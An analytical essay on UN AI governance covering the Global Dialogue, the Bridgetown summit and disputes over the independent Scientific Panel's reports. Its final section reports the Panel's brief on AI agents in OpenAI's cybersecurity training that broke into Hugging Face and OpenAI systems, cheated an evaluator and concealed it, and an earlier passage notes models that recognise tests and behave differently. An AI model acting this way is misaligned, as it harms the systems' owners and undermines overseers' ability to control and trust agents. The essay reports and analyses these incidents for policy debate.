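Guterres used his opening speech to ask for more than the Dialogue can deliver. He wanted common safety baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods of testing them. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would:

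- test any system that children can use, with independent oversight
- stop their systems from generating sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove such images
- connect children in distress to human help

He accepted that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, but said that AI "does not respect that line" and called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level" and say that she emphasized adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Aneja and Gupta describe the US as absent, but also say it chose to remain "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue. "Peripheral" is more accurate, since a US official spoke.

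China's minister of industry and information technology said that all countries had an equal right to develop AI, presented Chinese open-source models as a way to lower costs, and invited delegates to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". The group wanted capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, supported by voluntary finance, and wanted the Dialogue to connect discussion with implementation. Developing countries wanted different kinds of rules. Eswatini's prime minister asked for enforceable legal frameworks, saying voluntary principles were not enough, while Cambodia's minister wanted governance to enable AI's potential and "not constrain it".

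The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs found. The first is that AI has great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine who benefits. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

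Few governments would object to any of these four areas. None is devoted to the safety of advanced AI systems, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the session's four main topics and most groups outside government had ranked safety first. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had also asked for the summary to include "red lines", such as bans on mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. None of the four areas includes a ban. This may reflect a lack of agreement, since the co-chairs were looking for common ground rather than listing every proposal.

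### Whether the Dialogue is another talking shop

Aneja and Gupta argue that the UN can bring people together but has no authority to turn a dialogue into enforceable commitments. They think another place to discuss AI's harms adds little, because researchers and civil society have already documented most of those discussed in Geneva. They want the Dialogue to set clear expectations for companies and governments, including mandatory disclosures. Chatham House made a similar point before the first session, calling the new bodies "mostly powerless" but also the most inclusive forum on AI in the world.

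Oweke, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, makes the opposite case in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, arguing that only the UN lets every country help shape the rules. Many governments have had to accept international tax and debt systems designed mainly by others, and they see early UN talks as a way to avoid the same problem with AI. He expects that without a central forum, exclusive groups and incompatible national policies will fill the gap.

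The attendance figures support him. The Advisory Body had found that 118 countries were in none of seven prominent AI initiatives, and 163 countries came to Geneva. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion of AI. This is hard to take literally, because all member states sit in the General Assembly, which adopted resolution 79/325, but Geneva was probably the first large international meeting on AI for many of those 111 countries.

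Oweke also argues that the Dialogue can lead to concrete results, unlike the AI summits that individual countries host. The summaries will feed into the 2027 consultations, and those into the review, where states could add a negotiated outcome, begin work on a treaty or close both bodies. He is right that this path exists, but governments could have promised a resolution or a declaration in 2025 and chose neither. Universal membership also brings in many states with little influence over the companies that build advanced AI, and the United States, which has the most influence, sent an adviser. Tanner and colleagues heard participants agree that US engagement would improve any such forum's chances.

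### The Bridgetown summit

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown.

The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes Guterres asking member states there to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year". Speaking to reporters at the close, he asked them only to "begin discussions". According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not do all this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres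 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which would restore the task missing from the Dialogue.

The proposal goes further than the Advisory Body did in 2024, when it put off monitoring and verification until governments were readier. It is doubtful that they are readier now. An AFP report in The Express Tribune calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. It also notes that US technology executives had agreed to a voluntary code of conduct in September, which suggests that the US government prefers company promises to UN rules.

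The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI models should be sold only on the condition that governments can cut them off in an emergency.

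One year from the summit falls in November 2027, after the second Dialogue and during the Assembly session that will review the Compact. The consultations on common understandings could therefore supply material for the framework, if governments want one. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to press them. In Bridgetown, before the UN had selected his successor, he said he would advise that person that humanity must control AI properly to keep "control of our world".

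## The Scientific Panel, its reports and the dispute over its independence

The Dialogue relies on the Panel for its scientific evidence. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly gave the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and none can work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures.

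The Panel's members produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can describe a problem and possible responses, but they cannot tell governments which to choose. They may also issue thematic briefs on subjects of their choice. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs can update the General Assembly on the work and hear governments' views. According to the Panel's *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve the findings.

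This is the main difference from the IPCC, which partly inspired the Advisory Body's proposal for a panel. In June 2026 Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, compared the two bodies:

| | The Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the procedures | The co-chairs and vice-chairs, without guidance from governments | A plenary of all member states |
| Who approves the text | The Panel's own members | Experts write the reports, and governments approve the summaries for policymakers |
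| Time for each report | One year | Six to seven years |

The IPCC's long cycle leaves time for extensive review, and governments will find it harder to dismiss a summary they have approved. But Oweke notes that approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicized. A six-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI. The Panel works faster, but no government has endorsed its findings and its members have much less time to check them. The resolution does not explain how they should select evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements. According to Oweke, governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on fuller rules.

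### What governments wanted

Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so his account is first-hand but comes from one side. He recalls that developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The outcome is closer to the developed countries' position. The Secretary-General draws up the list of members for the Assembly to appoint, giving only "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

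Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies. These companies fund much of the research on AI, and Oweke thinks this research favours commercial uses over the study of social effects. He doubts that the protection will work, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies.

Governments were also wary of the UN itself. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for mandates and shrinking donations, lobby governments and interpret rules to suit themselves. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to handle only administration and logistics. They were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and they asked Guterres in the resolution to draw on the whole UN system, including its inter-agency working group on AI.

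The technology office, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. This does not breach the resolution, which never mentions the office, but according to Oweke, governments had tried to avoid this arrangement. The secretariat's work also goes beyond logistics. The FAQ allows for "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", and nine UN officials served as rapporteurs for the first report. There are some safeguards, as the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the three people who helped with drafting and editing answered to the Panel on content.

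### How the UN chose the members

Guterres invited applications between 25 September and 31 October 2025 and received over 2,600 from more than 140 countries. He recommended 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

The Assembly appointed all 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The United States asked for a vote, which it had not done in August 2025, and voted against, as did Paraguay. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US representative calling the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" important technologies. Since neither body can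 regulate anything, this was an objection to the UN working on AI at all. Few governments shared it. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

The UN's account gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Britain asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

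At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and is a prominent voice on catastrophic risks from AI. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize and campaigns for press freedom.

### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva session. The members had written it in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They based it on published research, with a list of 386 references, and described the result as a "broad consensus" in which nobody had to endorse every point. They divided the findings into seven domains:

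| Domain | A main finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Progress has not slowed and may be speeding up, while testing and oversight lag behind |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI tools built for a specific task bring measurable benefits if local services and skills can support them |
| Economy | AI speeds up some tasks, but it is unclear whether whole economies will gain, or who will benefit |
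| Security, systems and environment | AI helps both cyberattackers and defenders, and nobody can yet guarantee control of highly autonomous systems |
| Human rights, information and democracy | AI can persuade people with false claims as effectively as with true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI works well in few of the world's 7,000 languages, and people use chatbots for mental health support without good evidence that this is safe |
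| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

The members' central concern was an "evidence dilemma": governments can act now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. The evidence is thin partly because companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems and choose which results to share. The tests are also becoming less informative because some AI models were trained on the answers, others score almost perfectly, and some can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

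Some of the Panel's figures were out of date within five months. Its members cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). The members also reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for a model that could use tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

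The members stressed that the benefits of AI depend on how people use it. In India, AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, in a care network that already arranged follow-up treatment. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, and a version that gave guided hints improved them by 127%. Students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later assessment, but the guided version reduced this problem.

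The members acknowledged several uncertainties. Among US workers aged 22 to 25, employment in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to other jobs, but Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Economic forecasts ranged from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold increase in output if AI automated nearly all work. AI was reducing the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the members could not tell how much this increased the danger. They found little evidence about which governance instruments work. They warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not estimate how likely this was.

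The report shows signs of haste. The chapter on the economy states that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes the date to 1945 and does not limit the figure to the United States.

The Panel has not yet published a full annual report. The FAQ, written before the Geneva session, listed an "inaugural annual report" for July, but the members called the report they presented there preliminary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page schedules the next annual report for the second Dialogue in May 2027, and The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes it as a fuller, comprehensive report.

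### Whether the Panel is independent

A week after the release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel's members had not shown how they would stay independent of governments or companies. Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body.

The Panel's rules give governments no vote on the text of its reports, which reduces the risk, raised by Tucker and colleagues, that governments might filter them as they do the IPCC's summary. Money is a more serious concern, because the Panel thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but did not publish the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues proposed pooling contributions so that no donor's money could be linked to a particular report. They also wanted the Panel's scientific work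 kept firmly separate from the technology office, which has its own policy aims.

On industry ties, Tucker and colleagues objected that the public could not see members' interests, since the Panel had not published individual declarations. They did not accuse any member of bias. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues preferred the public database, together with a committee that could exclude members from work where they had a conflict. This is a reasonable request, because the Panel needs some people who know how companies build AI, and publishing their interests would not prevent them from serving.

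The critics also found it inconsistent for the report to warn about companies testing their own systems and then rely on evidence from those companies or groups close to them. One of their examples, the doubling time for software tasks, is weak because the figure comes from METR, which is not an AI developer. The report's account of AI finding security flaws is a better example because it draws partly on Anthropic's descriptions of its own model. The panel's members did not explain how they allowed for this.

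#### The choice of topics

Tucker and colleagues could not see why the members had emphasized the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems. They suspected the emphasis matched the research interests of the Panel's most prominent members. The report is more varied than this criticism suggests, with substantial passages on languages, children, jobs and discrimination. But the members said only that they had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. They did not explain how they had chosen them or publish the procedures that Britain had requested.

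The Panel's members took the idea of an evidence dilemma from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on general-purpose AI with contributions from over 100 experts. The members cited that review repeatedly, which is natural for a panel that summarizes existing work. But Bengio chaired the review and co-chairs the Panel, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

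The members also reported few of their disagreements, although documenting them is part of their stated purpose. Tucker and colleagues wanted them to set out competing views and the strength of the evidence for each. That would be more useful to governments than a consensus whose limits they cannot see.

#### Existing laws

Tucker and colleagues also objected that the members dwelt on the weaknesses of AI governance instead of building on existing laws and agreements. They cited the EU AI Act, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the Council of Europe's AI convention and China's binding rules on algorithms. They feared that governments would turn to arbitrary measures if they thought existing rules were inadequate. Their example was a US order in June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. But the order came before the report, so it is not evidence of the report's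 effect.

The members acknowledged existing law. They mentioned the EU's coming duty to report serious incidents, praised human rights impact assessments and wrote that "most instruments needed already exist". They questioned whether the instruments work, and Tucker and colleagues themselves called many governance frameworks "largely untested". Still, a closer look at the few binding laws would have helped governments now writing their own.

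#### A definition without developers

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the Panel's definition of AI. He traced how official definitions had gradually stopped mentioning people. In 2019 the OECD referred to "human-defined objectives", but it dropped the phrase in 2023. The EU AI Act also omits the phrase, but describes AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or design, and wrote that they "learn from experience". Salvaggio thought this wording made AI sound like a person and would lead governments to overlook the companies responsible.

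Salvaggio is right about the definition, but elsewhere in the report the members repeatedly hold companies responsible. They wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Salvaggio himself quoted their finding that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. His concern applies mainly if governments copy the definition into law without the surrounding text. Adding "designed by people" to the definition would easily fix that.

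### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. It is about a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the brief, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations broke into parts of both companies' systems between May and July. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible.

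The members relied on both companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. They defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release, Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it:

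- a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended
- the capability to pursue that goal
- an environment that allows the AI system to do so

He said that all three had come together in a real system and not just in a laboratory.

The members first concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. They were more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. More capable agents could be better at finding loopholes and avoiding detection, so stopping this breach does not prove that people could stop the next one. The members also inferred that a failure at one company could spread across borders, which might make AI safety a matter of collective security.

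They declined to predict a severe loss of control or to estimate its probability or timing. They also did not treat that uncertainty as a reason to think that AI systems will remain controllable. They described practices from aviation, nuclear power and other fields, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but made no recommendations.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had treated a company's failure as a technical mystery, and asked why the members had chosen this incident first. In July the members had suggested briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, while leaving room for other urgent issues. A breach that crossed company boundaries is a good candidate for a fast brief, but the members would have met less suspicion if they had published their criteria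 for choosing topics.

In the critics' view, the agents "did exactly" what OpenAI had built them to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving the agents a fixed goal, leaving no legitimate way to reach it and enforcing the rules weakly. The Panel's members also traced the behaviour to training, and stated that it followed from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment, so the disagreement is about emphasis. Better security might have prevented this breach, but weak security does not explain why the agents took harmful shortcuts, and fixing it would not stop other agents from taking them.

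The critics had a stronger case about language. The members wrote that agents "willingly" risked losing their reward for the benefit of the group, and compared some of the agents' reasoning to a human psychological pattern. An agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour, and the members had warned in July that such reasoning is useful only if it is faithful. The break-ins happened regardless of what the agents' notes meant, but claims about the agents' motives depend on how people interpret those notes.

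Finally, Tucker and colleagues argued that governments could hold companies legally liable without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe. The members had considered liability but thought it would be difficult to prove what caused the harm, decide what counts as reasonable care and cover losses too large for one company. Liability could give OpenAI and its competitors a strong reason to secure their tests. It would work best alongside research on safer training, because compensation comes only after the damage and may not cover the largest losses.
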